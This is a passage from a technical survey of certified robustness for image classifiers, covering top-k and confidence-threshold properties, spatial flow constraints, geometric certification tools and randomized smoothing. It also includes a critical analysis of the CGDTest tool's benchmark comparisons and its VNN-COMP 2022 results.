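Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the certified radius of a smoothed classifier to this case. Let p be the probability of the true label on a noisy copy, and let s_t be the combined probability of the t weakest among its k strongest rivals. The radius R solves

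Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) = min over t of Φ(Φ⁻¹(s_t) + R/σ) / t

The left side is the lowest probability that the true label can have after a move of length R. The true label can drop out of the top k only if k other labels are at least as probable. The least probable of any t other labels has at most 1/t of their combined probability, which gives the right side. For three labels with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 0.03 if the first label must stay on top and 0.11 if it only has to stay in the top two. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.5 and changes of Euclidean length below 0.5, Jia and colleagues certified 46.6% of images for k = 1 and 62.8% for k = 5.

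Zhou and colleagues certify the same property against patches that can contain any pixels. Their method, CostCert, classifies many partly hidden copies of an image and counts each result as a vote. In one of their examples, "panda" has nine votes, and "cat" and "dog" have four each. A patch controls three of the panda votes, which leaves panda with six. An earlier method, PatchGuard, checks each rival separately. Either could reach seven votes, so PatchGuard guarantees panda only third place. CostCert adds up the votes both rivals would need to tie with panda. They need four in total and the patch controls only three, so panda stays in the top two. With patches 96 pixels wide, CostCert reached a certified accuracy of up to 57.3%, while PatchGuard certified nothing.

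These certificates refer to the true label, which nobody knows when the network is in use. In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) therefore considered requiring the set of top k labels to stay the same. This requirement is not weaker than ordinary robustness. With b = 2.5, the small network always gives the label y, but its top two labels change from y and C at (0, 0) to y and A at (1, 0).

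Relaxed top-K robustness requires the set of the k highest-scoring labels to stay the same for at least one k up to a chosen maximum. Affinity robustness is stricter and also requires all labels in the set to belong to an approved group, such as similar animals. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the share of images with a correct certificate was 28.1% under ordinary robustness, 36.0% with sets of up to five labels, and 32.3% when the labels in a set had to belong to the same broader category.

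### Ignoring low-confidence errors

A user may also want to ignore errors that the network makes with low confidence, for example if a person reviews all uncertain answers. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, count a wrong label as a failure only if its softmax probability reaches a threshold τ. Softmax is not linear, so they replace this condition with a required lead over every other logit:

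z_i ≥ z_j + δ for every other label j, where δ = −ln(1/τ − 1)

As with the disguised constraint, there are K − 1 alternatives with K − 1 inequalities each. The straight-line argument doesn't apply, because a wrong label can rank first without reaching the threshold.

The replacement is sound for thresholds of at least 50%, meaning that if no input meets the new condition, no error reaches the threshold. However, an input can meet the condition with a confidence below τ. In the small network with b = 1.5, A never leads y by more than 0.5, and its confidence never exceeds 50.6%. For τ = 80%, the required lead is 1.39, so a verifier can prove the property. For τ = 60%, the required lead is 0.41, and the verifier reports (1, 0) as a counterexample even though A's confidence there is below 60%.

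Most verifiers work best with simple output conditions, so Afzal and colleagues add layers that combine all the inequalities into a single output. For example, a sum of ReLUs is zero exactly when none of their inputs is positive, so it can express "and". Combining "and" with "or" introduces a small error that they can bound.

They ran α,β-CROWN on the extended networks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, higher thresholds led to more proofs and fewer violations. On 45 traffic-sign instances, the threshold made no difference. Even at 98%, the tool found 42 violations and timed out on the other three. In one case, the network misclassified an 80 km/h speed limit sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence. High confidence may partly reflect the scale of a network's logits. Multiplying the small network's logits by 100, as in the gradient-masking example, raises its confidence at (1, 0) from 50.6% to almost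 100%.

Afzal and colleagues also tested relaxed top-2 robustness on 395 MNIST and CIFAR-10 instances. Ordinary robustness implies this weaker property, yet α,β-CROWN proved top-2 robustness for only 58.5% of the instances, compared with 71.7% for ordinary robustness. Timeouts rose from 12.7% to 32.2%. They attribute the increase to the more complex condition and the added layers. A user who needs only the weaker guarantee would therefore do better to try the ordinary check first.

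## Flow constraints: moving pixels instead of recolouring them

A flow constraint limits how pixels move, whereas a norm ball limits how much their values change. Flow constraints allow an image to be slightly stretched, bent or shifted, which can change some pixel values greatly while the picture looks the same to a person.

### The spatial attack

The flow constraint comes from stAdv, an attack that Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. The attack gives each pixel of the altered image a displacement (Δu, Δv), which points to where in the original image the pixel gets its value. Together, the displacements form a displacement field, or flow.

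That place usually lies between pixels, so the attack uses bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. A pixel at horizontal distance a and vertical distance b from the place gets the weight (1 − a)(1 − b). Because the result varies continuously with the displacements, the attack can use gradients to adjust them. It minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow

L_adv is the amount by which the target label's logit trails the highest other logit, and it is zero once the target leads. L_flow, the flow loss, adds up the differences between neighbouring displacements:

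L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

Here p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p. The weight τ, 0.05 in the main experiments, sets how strongly the attack favours smooth fields.

The attack succeeded in at least 99.95% of cases on three MNIST networks, and in 99.56% and 98.84% on two CIFAR-10 networks. Pixels tended to move furthest along the edges of objects. To test whether people notice the changes, Xiao and colleagues showed participants an original photograph and its altered version side by side for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. Across 2,740 judgements, the 93 participants chose the altered version 47.01% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the alterations were almost invisible at that viewing time.

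Adversarial training against norm-ball attacks gave only partial protection against stAdv, which succeeded in 28% to 50% of cases on networks trained this way. FGSM and C&W, which both change pixel values, succeeded in 1% to 23%. The comparison favours stAdv because FGSM and C&W had to stay within a fixed norm ball, while stAdv had only a penalty on roughness and no fixed limit.

### Half a pixel across a sharp edge

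Norm balls handle movement badly, as a row of six pixels shows. The row is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Suppose every pixel takes its value from half a pixel further right, with the last value repeated at the border. The third pixel's value then comes from halfway between a black pixel and a white one, so the row becomes 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.

The half-pixel shift changes the third pixel by half the brightness range, about 16 times the usual limit of 8/255, so a proof for that limit doesn't cover the shift. An L-infinity ball only contains the shifted row if ε is at least 0.5, which is too large for a useful proof because the ball then also contains a uniformly grey row.

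### What the flow loss leaves open

All displacements in the shifted row are equal, so its flow loss is zero. The loss would also be zero for a shift of three pixels, which turns the whole row white. Limiting the flow loss alone therefore doesn't limit how far pixels move.

The flow loss depends on the displacement field as well as the two images. The row 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 also results if only the third pixel moves by half a pixel. That pixel's displacement then differs by 0.5 from that of each of its two neighbours, and since the sum counts every pair twice, the flow loss is 2. The same two images can therefore have a flow loss of 0 or 2. For some other pairs of images, no displacement field turns one into the other, because interpolation can't produce a value brighter than the brightest original pixel.

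CGDTest's definition of the constraint resolves neither problem. Nagisetty and colleagues write it as L_Flow(x, x′) ≤ δ, which treats the loss as a function of two images. They set no limit on displacement and give neither a value for δ nor a rule for choosing the field. Their main text also mistakenly cites the stAdv paper's equation for interpolation instead of its equation for the flow loss. The CGD algorithm changes pixel values directly, so it has no displacement field to apply the loss to.

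One could define L_Flow(x, x′) as the smallest loss of any field that turns x into x′, although finding that field is itself an optimisation problem. The constraint would then allow the original image to be shifted so far that the object leaves the frame. As with the disguised constraint, almost any classifier would fail on some image in this set.

Later attacks use clearer limits. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) caps the field's flow loss, which removes the ambiguity but still permits large shifts. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) limits the size of the displacement field instead. It also reports that the original attack tends to rearrange pixels locally, whatever the value of τ, so the penalty doesn't guarantee a smooth deformation.

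### Proving robustness to smooth displacements

Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, define the perturbation set with two separate limits:

- δ is the furthest that any pixel may move. In the main experiments it applies to the horizontal and vertical movement separately.
- γ is the largest permitted difference between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, again in each direction separately.

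A uniform shift satisfies any γ but still has to respect δ. Setting γ to infinity removes the smoothness requirement.

The six-pixel row can illustrate the proof. Suppose a network detects the edge and its margin is x4 − x3 − 0.2, where x3 and x4 are the values of the third and fourth pixels. The margin on the original row is 0.8. Let v and w be the displacements of these two pixels, with δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.25.

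1. Find the range of each pixel. The third pixel can take any value from 0 to 0.5, and the fourth any value from 0.5 to 1. These ranges alone only guarantee a margin of 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.2.
2. Bound each pixel by a linear function of its displacement. Here, x3 ≤ 0.25 + 0.5v and x4 ≥ 0.75 + 0.5w.
3. Substitute these bounds into the margin, which is then at least 0.3 + 0.5(w − v).
4. Apply the smoothness limit. Since w − v is at least −0.25, the margin is at least 0.175, which proves the network robust.

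Without the last step, w − v could be as low as −1 and the bound would again be −0.2. This time the failure is real, because if v = 0.5 and w = −0.5, both pixels take their value from the midpoint of the edge and the network does not detect the edge. The network is therefore robust to smooth displacements of half a pixel but not to arbitrary ones.

For a two-dimensional image, step 1 finds the smallest and largest interpolated values over a small square around the pixel. Grid lines cut this square into pieces, and the extremes always lie at the corners of the pieces, so the tool only has to check a few points. Step 2 finds the linear bounds by solving a small linear program.

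Ruoss and colleagues added these constraints to two existing methods. DeepPoly first works backwards through the network until the margin is a linear function of the pixels. A linear program then minimises that function subject to the pixel ranges, the linear bounds and the smoothness limits. The MILP version adds the same variables and inequalities to the exact encoding of the network.

For greyscale images without a smoothness limit, the pixel ranges describe the perturbation set exactly, so MILP can decide every case given enough time. The ranges lose some precision for colour images because they treat the three colour values of a pixel as independent, although the values move together. A smoothness limit also makes the description inexact, since the linear bounds on the pixels are only a relaxation. When the description is inexact, MILP may fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

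### Certified rates with and without smoothness

The table shows the percentage of 100 test images that each method certified for δ = 0.4. MILP had five minutes per image.

| Network | DeepPoly, no smoothness limit | DeepPoly, γ = 0.001 | MILP, no smoothness limit | MILP, γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small, trained on displacement attacks | 6 | 77 | 89 | 99 |
| MNIST, small, DiffAI | 74 | 77 | 76 | 92 |
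| MNIST, large, DiffAI | 78 | 78 | 84 | 92 |
| CIFAR-10, small, DiffAI | 31 | 37 | 38 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10, medium, DiffAI | 36 | 43 | 42 | 58 |

DiffAI is a training method that makes networks easier to verify. DeepPoly certified far more images for networks trained with DiffAI than for the network trained on displacement attacks, even though the DiffAI networks had trained against norm-ball noise rather than displacements. MILP certified 89 of the displacement-trained network's images under the same constraint, so DeepPoly's low count for that network came from loose bounds, not from fragility.

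The smoothness limit raises the certification rates by tightening the relaxation and by excluding images, some of which may be counterexamples. At γ = 0.001, it permits little more than uniform shifts, since the displacement can vary by at most 0.027 pixels across the 28 pixels of an MNIST row. The highest rates in the table therefore apply to shifts of less than half a pixel with almost no bending. A looser limit of γ = 0.1 helps less. For the small CIFAR-10 network, MILP certified 46 images at this limit, compared with 69 at γ = 0.001.

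The small CIFAR-10 network's 69% must be either the share of correctly classified images that are robust or the share of all images whose label stays the same, right or wrong. The rates are not certified accuracies, which count only images that are both correctly classified and robust, because this network classifies just 42.6% of the test set correctly.

MILP certifies far fewer images as the maximum displacement δ grows. Without a smoothness limit, it certified 91% of images for the small MNIST DiffAI network at δ = 0.3, 50% at δ = 0.5 and 5% at δ = 0.9. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues tested was a CIFAR-10 residual network with 108,000 units. At δ = 0.4, adding a smoothness limit of γ = 0.1 raised the share of images certified for this network from 87% to 89%, but increased the average time from about 7 to 19 minutes per image.

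### Could verifiers handle flow constraints in 2023?

By 2023, ERAN could certify networks against smooth displacement fields. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* had appeared at a conference in February 2021, and Ruoss and colleagues had released their code as part of ERAN. Yet in their 2023 CGDTest paper, Nagisetty and colleagues list ERAN and every other verifier in their comparison as unable to test flow constraints.

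It could not have accepted the constraint as Nagisetty and colleagues wrote it, because that version doesn't limit displacement. But the flow loss counts each neighbouring pair twice, so if the loss is at most L, no two neighbouring displacements differ by more than L/2. A proof with γ = L/2 then covers every field that has a flow loss of at most L and also moves no pixel further than δ.

The proof may be hard to obtain because this set also contains fields with a much higher flow loss. Network size would have been another obstacle. The models in the CGDTest experiments had up to 138 million parameters, and Ruoss and colleagues did not attempt ImageNet networks because they considered existing ones either impossible to certify or very inaccurate.

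### Rotation, scaling and translation

A rotation is also a smooth displacement field, but it moves pixels farther the farther they are from the centre. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 10° moves some corner pixels by 2.9 pixels along one axis. Only rotations of up to about 1.8° keep every displacement within δ = 0.5, so Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods for rotations.

These methods exploit the fact that a single number, the angle, determines every pixel. This also helps testers, because they can try thousands of angles one by one, while gradient attacks don't reliably find the worst one. A failure could still lie between two tested angles, so a proof has to cover the whole range.

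DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, encloses each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle. Noémie Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe three steps for the lower bound:

1. Rotate the image by a number of sample angles. For each pixel, find the line that stays below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap. The line may still be too high between samples.
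2. Compute a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast the gap between pixel value and line can change with the angle.
3. Divide the range of angles into small pieces and measure the gap at the middle of each. Use the Lipschitz constant to find how low the gap could fall elsewhere in the piece, and lower the line by the worst shortfall.

For example, suppose the gap is 0.02 at the middle of a piece 0.2° wide and can change by at most 0.5 per degree. Every angle in the piece is within 0.1° of the middle, so the gap is at least 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03 throughout. Lowering the line by 0.03 therefore makes it a valid bound for the whole piece. A verifier can then treat the rotation as an extra first layer of the network, with the angle as its only input.

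DeepG solves a separate linear program for each pixel and keeps splitting the piece with the worst shortfall. Super-DeepG, by Noémie Cohen and colleagues, replaces both procedures with fixed formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. In step 1, the best line must touch at least one sample, so Super-DeepG computes the best line through each sample and keeps the best of these.

The following results come from the first 100 test images. Super-DeepG ran on a GPU, while DeepG, which has no GPU support, ran on a 20-core processor.

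| Alteration | Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | DeepG certified | Super-DeepG certified | DeepG time per image | Super-DeepG time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to ±30° | MNIST | 98% | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| Rotation up to ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 74% | 65% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.6 s |
| Scaling | CIFAR-10 | 79% | 69% | 75% | 248 s | 0.83 s |
| Shearing | CIFAR-10 | 72% | 69% | 69% | 278 s | 0.71 s |
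| Translation up to ±1 pixel | MNIST | 99% | 98% | 98% | 461 s | 1.3 s |

Both tools certify almost every image that the MNIST networks classify correctly. They manage this for rotations of 30° by splitting the range into narrow intervals and verifying each one separately. Super-DeepG certified 86% of the MNIST images with 6° intervals and 98% with 1° intervals. Splitting doesn't work for general displacement fields, because a CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 displacement values and halving the range of each would produce 2^2048 cases.

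The tool FGV encloses each operation in the rotation formula separately, which is fast but gives loose bounds, so it relies on extremely narrow intervals. For rotations of up to 10° on a CIFAR-10 network not trained specifically for FGV, its certified accuracy levelled off at 23%, compared with 65% for another tool, Super-DeepG. On networks trained specifically for FGV, the two tools did about equally well.

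PWL, a 2024 tool by Ben Batten and colleagues, bounds each pixel by several line segments instead of one line. With 6° intervals on MNIST, it certified 91% of images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG, but Super-DeepG with 1° intervals certified more images than PWL did and was also faster. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented PWL and extended it to camera motion. For 5° rotations of CIFAR-10 images, the new version reduced the average time to compute the bounds from 910 to 99 seconds.

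These methods are only starting to work on larger images. Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5° on a TinyImageNet network from the verification competition, while FGV certified 10% before it ran out of memory. The network had no special training for rotations.

### Smoothing over deformations

Randomised smoothing can certify robustness to pixel movement if the noise alters the pixels' positions instead of their values. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) does this in two ways. The first adds independent noise to every pixel's position. With normally distributed noise, the certified radius R has the same formula as for pixel values, but R now limits the Euclidean length of the whole displacement field.

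This limit is strict because every moved pixel adds to the length. Shifting a CIFAR-10 image by one pixel moves 1,024 pixels by one unit each, which gives a length of √1024 = 32. With 100,000 samples, R can't exceed about 3.8σ, so certifying the shift would require σ to be at least 8.4 pixels. Noise that large would scramble an image only 32 pixels wide. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that this certificate may cover only imperceptible deformations.

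The second version adds noise to the parameters of a deformation, such as the angle of a rotation or the six numbers that define any combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing. It can also describe a displacement field as a sum of a few slowly varying waves. Such a field is always smooth, so this is the closest that randomized smoothing comes to a flow constraint. For rotations, the method's certified accuracy was 96.8% on MNIST (up to 30°), 91.8% on CIFAR-10 (up to 10°) and 39% on ImageNet (up to 10°).

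These certificates assume that the system has the original image and that the attacker changes only the angle. The attacker's angle and the random angle then combine into a single rotation. In practice, a system often receives an already rotated image, and smoothing rotates it again. Interpolating twice doesn't give the same result as interpolating once. For example, if the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 moves half a pixel one way and then half a pixel back, it becomes 0, 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1, 1.

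Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) account for this error in *TSS*. They call an alteration resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with a different parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable, and so is translation by whole pixels if nothing is lost at the border. For resolvable alterations, smoothing over the parameter is enough.

Interpolation makes rotation and scaling non-resolvable. For rotation, for example, TSS rotates the image to many sample angles and certifies each version against small changes in pixel values. It then uses a Lipschitz bound to show that the image rotated by any angle in between differs from the nearest sample by less than the certified amount. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 30.4% for rotations of up to 30°.

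This is lower than the 39% for DeformRS, but it covers three times the range of angles and lets the attacker supply the rotated image. Alfarra and colleagues note that the two methods are not directly comparable. Unlike the deterministic tools, both methods scale to ImageNet, but they give only the probabilistic guarantees of randomised smoothing.

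## One comparison of fourteen tools on all three constraint types

Nagisetty and colleagues' CGDTest paper compared how quickly 14 tools solved tasks on image classifiers under norm-ball, disguised and flow constraints. CGDTest did much better than the other tools on disguised and flow constraints. The experiment is good evidence that gradient searches find failures quickly. But almost every norm-ball task had a counterexample, so the experiment barely tested whether verifiers can prove that none exists.

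### Tools, networks and scoring

The tools were:

- six attacks that mainly follow gradients: CGDTest, AutoAttack, FGSM, BIM (which repeats the FGSM step), C&W (by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner) and B&B (by Wieland Brendel, Matthias Bethge and colleagues)
- three other searches: random fuzzing, DLFuzz and a genetic algorithm
- five verifiers: CROWN-IBP, ERAN, nnenum, MIPVerify and Marabou

Each task combined a network, a constraint and one of 25 randomly chosen test images. Each tool had 600 seconds per task on a machine with a 1.9 GHz Intel i5-4300U laptop processor and 16 GB of memory.

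Nagisetty and colleagues scored the tools with PAR2, a measure used in competitions between logic solvers. A task counts as solved if the tool finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. Each solved task adds its solving time in seconds to the tool's score, and each unsolved task adds twice the time limit, here 1,200 seconds. Lower scores are better.

The 2023 paper gives the networks' sizes as 6,000 to 138 million parameters, but the largest network behind these scores probably had only 11 million. Ten of the 14 tools already appear in the first author's thesis, *Domain Knowledge Guided Testing and Training of Neural Networks* (Nagisetty, 2021), with nearly the same scores, so most of the table below dates from 2021. The only real difference is C&W's norm-ball score, which is exactly 2,000 seconds lower in the paper. The thesis lists 26 networks: a small digit classifier trained to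 resist PGD, the ImageNet classifier ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, and 24 benchmark networks. The 138-million-parameter network is VGG-16, which CGDTest was tested on later, in the 2022 verification competition.

### From scores to unsolved tasks

The table of scores doesn't include the number of tasks each tool left unsolved, but it is possible to work out a range. Random fuzzing has a score of exactly 780,000 on two constraints, which is 650 × 1,200. There were therefore 650 tasks per constraint (26 networks with 25 images each), and fuzzing solved none of them. Since a solved task adds at most 600 seconds, a tool with score S and U unsolved tasks must satisfy

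1,200·U ≤ S ≤ 1,200·U + 600·(650 − U)

The table shows each score in seconds, with the possible number of unsolved tasks in brackets. A dash means Nagisetty and colleagues list the tool as unable to test the constraint.

| Tool | Norm ball | Disguised | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 17,459 (0–14) | – | – |
| B&B | 18,260 (0–15) | – | – |
| CGDTest | 18,476 (0–15) | 143,011 (0–119) | 45,171 (0–37) |
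| C&W | 19,713 (0–16) | – | – |
| BIM | 23,121 (0–19) | – | – |
| FGSM | 43,221 (0–36) | – | – |
| CROWN-IBP | 585,099 (326–487) | 606,400 (361–505) | – |
| ERAN | 600,041 (351–500) | 647,970 (430–539) | – |
| nnenum | 604,636 (358–503) | 642,475 (421–535) | – |
| MIPVerify | 653,736 (440–544) | 703,007 (522–585) | – |
| Marabou | 703,057 (522–585) | 728,377 (564–606) | – |
| Genetic algorithm | 703,212 (523–586) | 735,509 (576–612) | 761,187 (619–634) |
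| DLFuzz | 707,066 (529–589) | – | – |
| Random fuzzing | 734,822 (575–612) | 780,000 (650) | 780,000 (650) |

On norm balls, CGDTest and AutoAttack are effectively tied, with CGDTest trailing by 1,017 seconds, less than the penalty for a single unsolved task. CGDTest solved at least 531 of the disguised tasks and at least 613 of the flow tasks, while the genetic algorithm solved between 16 and 31 of the flow tasks.

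### The 309% and 1,500% leads

Lower scores are better in this comparison. Nagisetty and colleagues report that the next best tool's score was 309.13% higher than CGDTest's on disguised constraints and over 1,500% higher on flow constraints.

The first figure mixes two columns by comparing CGDTest's disguised score of 143,011 with CROWN-IBP's norm-ball score of 585,099. CROWN-IBP's disguised score was 606,400, which is 324% higher than CGDTest's, so the mistake slightly understates CGDTest's advantage. Measured relative to CROWN-IBP's score, CGDTest's was 76% lower.

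The second figure is correct, since the genetic algorithm's score was 1,585% higher. However, the only other methods tested on flow constraints were the genetic algorithm and random fuzzing. The comparison included no verifiers and no other gradient attacks, not even stAdv, which introduced the flow constraint. Comparing against stAdv would have been much more informative, because it also uses gradients.

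The paper also does not fully specify the flow constraint, so readers cannot check whether the images counted as CGDTest's successes in the flow tasks were smooth deformations of the originals.

### Almost nothing to prove

AutoAttack found counterexamples for at least 636 of the 650 norm-ball tasks. If those were valid, a verifier could have earned credit for a proof on at most 14 tasks. The experiment therefore measured how fast tools find failures, which is what attacks are designed to do. A set of mostly robust networks could have reversed the ranking, because even the best attack scores 1,200 on every robust input.

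The radius of the norm ball probably explains why so few inputs were robust. Nagisetty and colleagues give ε as 0.2 in the main text and 0.02 in the appendix. The results fit 0.2 much better, since that radius lets every pixel change by a fifth of its range. According to the thesis, the images came from MNIST and ImageNet, and ResNet-18 was the ImageNet network, so most of the other networks presumably classified MNIST digits. In the 2022 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 90 MNIST instances robust at radii of 0.03 and 0.05, so it would be surprising if almost every input had a counterexample at 0.02.

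Verifiers had even less to prove on the disguised and flow tasks, because almost any classifier has failures of both kinds when there is no limit on how far the image may move from the original. The disguised tasks that CGDTest left unsolved, up to 119 of them, therefore almost certainly have counterexamples that it missed. A verifier would also have to bound the network over all valid images at once, which makes its relaxations extremely loose.

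CROWN-IBP is mainly a training method that bounds a network's outputs, and it doesn't search for counterexamples by itself. Its norm-ball score means it solved at least 163 tasks, but at most 14 of these can be correct proofs if AutoAttack's counterexamples were valid. The other 149 or more must then be wrong proofs, or counterexamples from some added search. Nagisetty and colleagues don't report proofs and counterexamples separately, so their paper doesn't show which these are.

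### Why the verifiers solved so few tasks

Nagisetty and colleagues conclude that the verifiers did well on the smaller networks but failed to scale to the larger ones. The scores don't support this explanation. Even if ERAN had failed on all 50 tasks for ResNet-18 and the PGD-trained digit classifier, it would still have left at least 301 of the other 600 norm-ball tasks unsolved. The digit classifier also has only 12,534 parameters, while the 2021 competition included networks with millions.

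Some of the failures may come from how the tools were set up. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* describes an incomplete mode of ERAN that runs PGD before trying to prove anything. BIM, a close relative of PGD, left at most 19 norm-ball tasks unsolved, so ERAN should have solved most norm-ball tasks in this mode if it could load the networks. Its score suggests that the attack was switched off, ran too slowly or didn't work on many of the networks.

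The laptop processor was another disadvantage for ERAN and the CROWN family, which can use a GPU to compute bounds. The organisers of the 2021 competition noted that tools using a GPU generally did better. A year later, competitors could choose a machine with a GPU or one with 64 virtual processors, at about three dollars an hour. A limit of 600 seconds on a laptop processor allows far less computation.

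### What "unable to test" means

The dashes in the table partly reflect the input formats the tools accept, not only the limits of their methods. For example, AutoAttack has no option for disguised constraints, but bisection can turn almost any counterexample AutoAttack finds into a disguised one.

The same is true of flow constraints. Nagisetty writes in the thesis that verifiers "can theoretically" test spatial changes but that the available tools did not allow it. However, ERAN could already certify smooth displacement fields by then. The genetic algorithm and random fuzzing could accept all three types of constraint because they only need to check or score each candidate, but they solved few or none of the flow tasks.

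CGDTest's advantage in this experiment is that a user can write a new constraint as a formula and start searching immediately. The table shows that CGDTest works much better than a search without gradients, but not that it would beat a gradient attack adapted to the same constraint.

### Fifth place at VNN-COMP 2022

Nagisetty and colleagues also entered CGDTest in the 2022 verification competition, where it came fifth of 11 tools. The organisers' report, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* by Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), confirms the placing. CGDTest scored 408.4 out of a possible 1,300, behind α,β-CROWN (1,274.9), MN-BaB (1,017.5), VeriNet (892.4) and nnenum (534.0). AVeriNN was also incomplete, because it always computes an overapproximation of the possible outputs, although Nagisetty and colleagues describe CGDTest as the only incomplete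 tool taking part.

CGDTest placed fifth with credit for 405 answers, 304 of which were "proven", even though a gradient search can't prove anything. Guanting Pan, who prepared the competition version with Nagisetty and colleagues, explained in a 2023 research report that the developers set a threshold for each benchmark. CGDTest reported "proven" if the lowest constraint loss that the search found was above the threshold, and "unknown" if the loss was lower but not zero. The "proven" answers were therefore guesses based on a failed search, and Pan acknowledges that they could be wrong. This made the competition version unsound as well as incomplete.

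The scoring worked much as in 2026, except that a wrong answer cost 100 points instead of 150 and the fastest tools earned a small bonus. A guess of "proven" therefore earned full points unless another tool produced a valid counterexample. CGDTest's results were as follows:

| Benchmark | Credited as proven | Credited as violated | Wrong answers | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet | 95 | 0 | 3 | 89.2 |
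| CIFAR bias field | 71 | 0 | 1 | 99.3 |
| SRI ResNet A | 26 | 6 | 0 | 98.9 |
| SRI ResNet B | 22 | 10 | 0 | 78.2 |
| All others | 90 | 85 | 37 | 42.8 |

About 90% of the score came from the first four benchmarks, where nearly all the credited answers were "proven". Guessing "proven" worked there because many of the instances were likely to be robust. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the designers had removed every image on which a PGD attack with 20 restarts succeeded. For the two SRI benchmarks, they had set each radius 30% below the smallest one at which an attack had succeeded. On the bias-field benchmark, CGDTest answered "proven" every time and was wrong once. It also received credit for 95 "proven" answers on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, although α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier there, could prove only 69.

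Müller and colleagues counted 41 wrong results from CGDTest and six from the other tools combined, excluding one case in which α,β-CROWN gave the correct result but failed to save its counterexample. They note that CGDTest often reported "proven" when other tools had found counterexamples. If all 41 errors were false "proven" results, and CGDTest had instead reported "unknown" whenever its search found no counterexample, it would have scored around 175 points and come eighth.

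The number of violations found is a fairer measure of a search tool like CGDTest. On competition hardware, the leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and VeriNet, found 227 and 228 violations, more than twice CGDTest's 101. This is the reverse of what the laptop experiment suggests. The exception was VGG-16, where CGDTest found two violations and no other tool found more than one, but four wrong answers reduced CGDTest's score for that benchmark to zero.

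CGDTest did not compete in 2021. Nagisetty and colleagues later ran it on the supported benchmarks from that year, and it placed fifth of 13 tools by PAR2. Its score was 11,009 seconds, compared with 7,373 for α,β-CROWN. PAR2 has no penalty for wrong answers, which favours a tool that guesses. CGDTest must have reported "proven" in this comparison too, because it came second on ACAS Xu, where only about a quarter of the 186 properties have a counterexample. The search tool DNNF, which did compete in 2021, reported only the violations it found. It gave no wrong answers and came last of the 12 teams in the official ranking, which α,β-CROWN won.

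## Other constraints: lighting, camera motion, text and relations between inputs

CGDTest accepts a new constraint as a formula, whereas most verifiers take a range for each input value. A user can often encode other constraints for these verifiers by adding layers to the front of the network that compute the altered image from a few parameters, such as a change in brightness. The verifier then checks the combined network over a range for each parameter.

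### Brightness and contrast as extra layers

A simple model of a lighting change turns every pixel value x_i into

x_i′ = c·x_i + b

where c changes the contrast and b the brightness. The original image is fixed, so the x_i are constants and the formula is linear in c and b. A single linear layer with two inputs can therefore compute the whole altered image. Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1, which takes two ReLUs per pixel, since clip(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

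The edge detector from the flow-constraint example shows the benefit of this. Its input is the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, and its margin is x4 − x3 − 0.2. Here c ranges from 0.7 to 1.3 and b from −0.3 to 0.3.

1. Before clipping, the third pixel is b and the fourth is c + b. After clipping, the third ranges from 0 to 0.3 and the fourth from 0.4 to 1.
2. A verifier that receives only these two ranges finds a failure at x3 = 0.3 and x4 = 0.4, where the margin is −0.1.
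3. No lighting change in the set produces that row. The third pixel reaches 0.3 only if b = 0.3, and the fourth pixel is then 1.
4. A verifier that receives c and b can split on the sign of b. If b is positive or zero, the margin is at least 0.5. If b is negative, the third pixel is 0, the fourth is at least 0.4, and the margin is at least 0.2. This proves the detector robust.

Because there are only two parameters, splitting the input ranges also works well. Attacks benefit too, since they can follow the gradient back through the extra layers to c and b, or try many combinations of the two. The proof covers only the alteration that the layers compute, so a uniform change in brightness is covered but a shadow across half the image is not.

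### Filters and time warps

*Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (Duong, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses such layers for filters and time warps. Its tool, VeriS, sets the strength of the alteration with one parameter, z, where 0 leaves the input unchanged and 1 applies the alteration in full.

A filter, such as a blur or an echo, replaces each value with a weighted sum of nearby values, using the same weights everywhere. If F is the fully filtered version of the input x, VeriS checks all inputs of the form

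x′ = x + z·(F − x)

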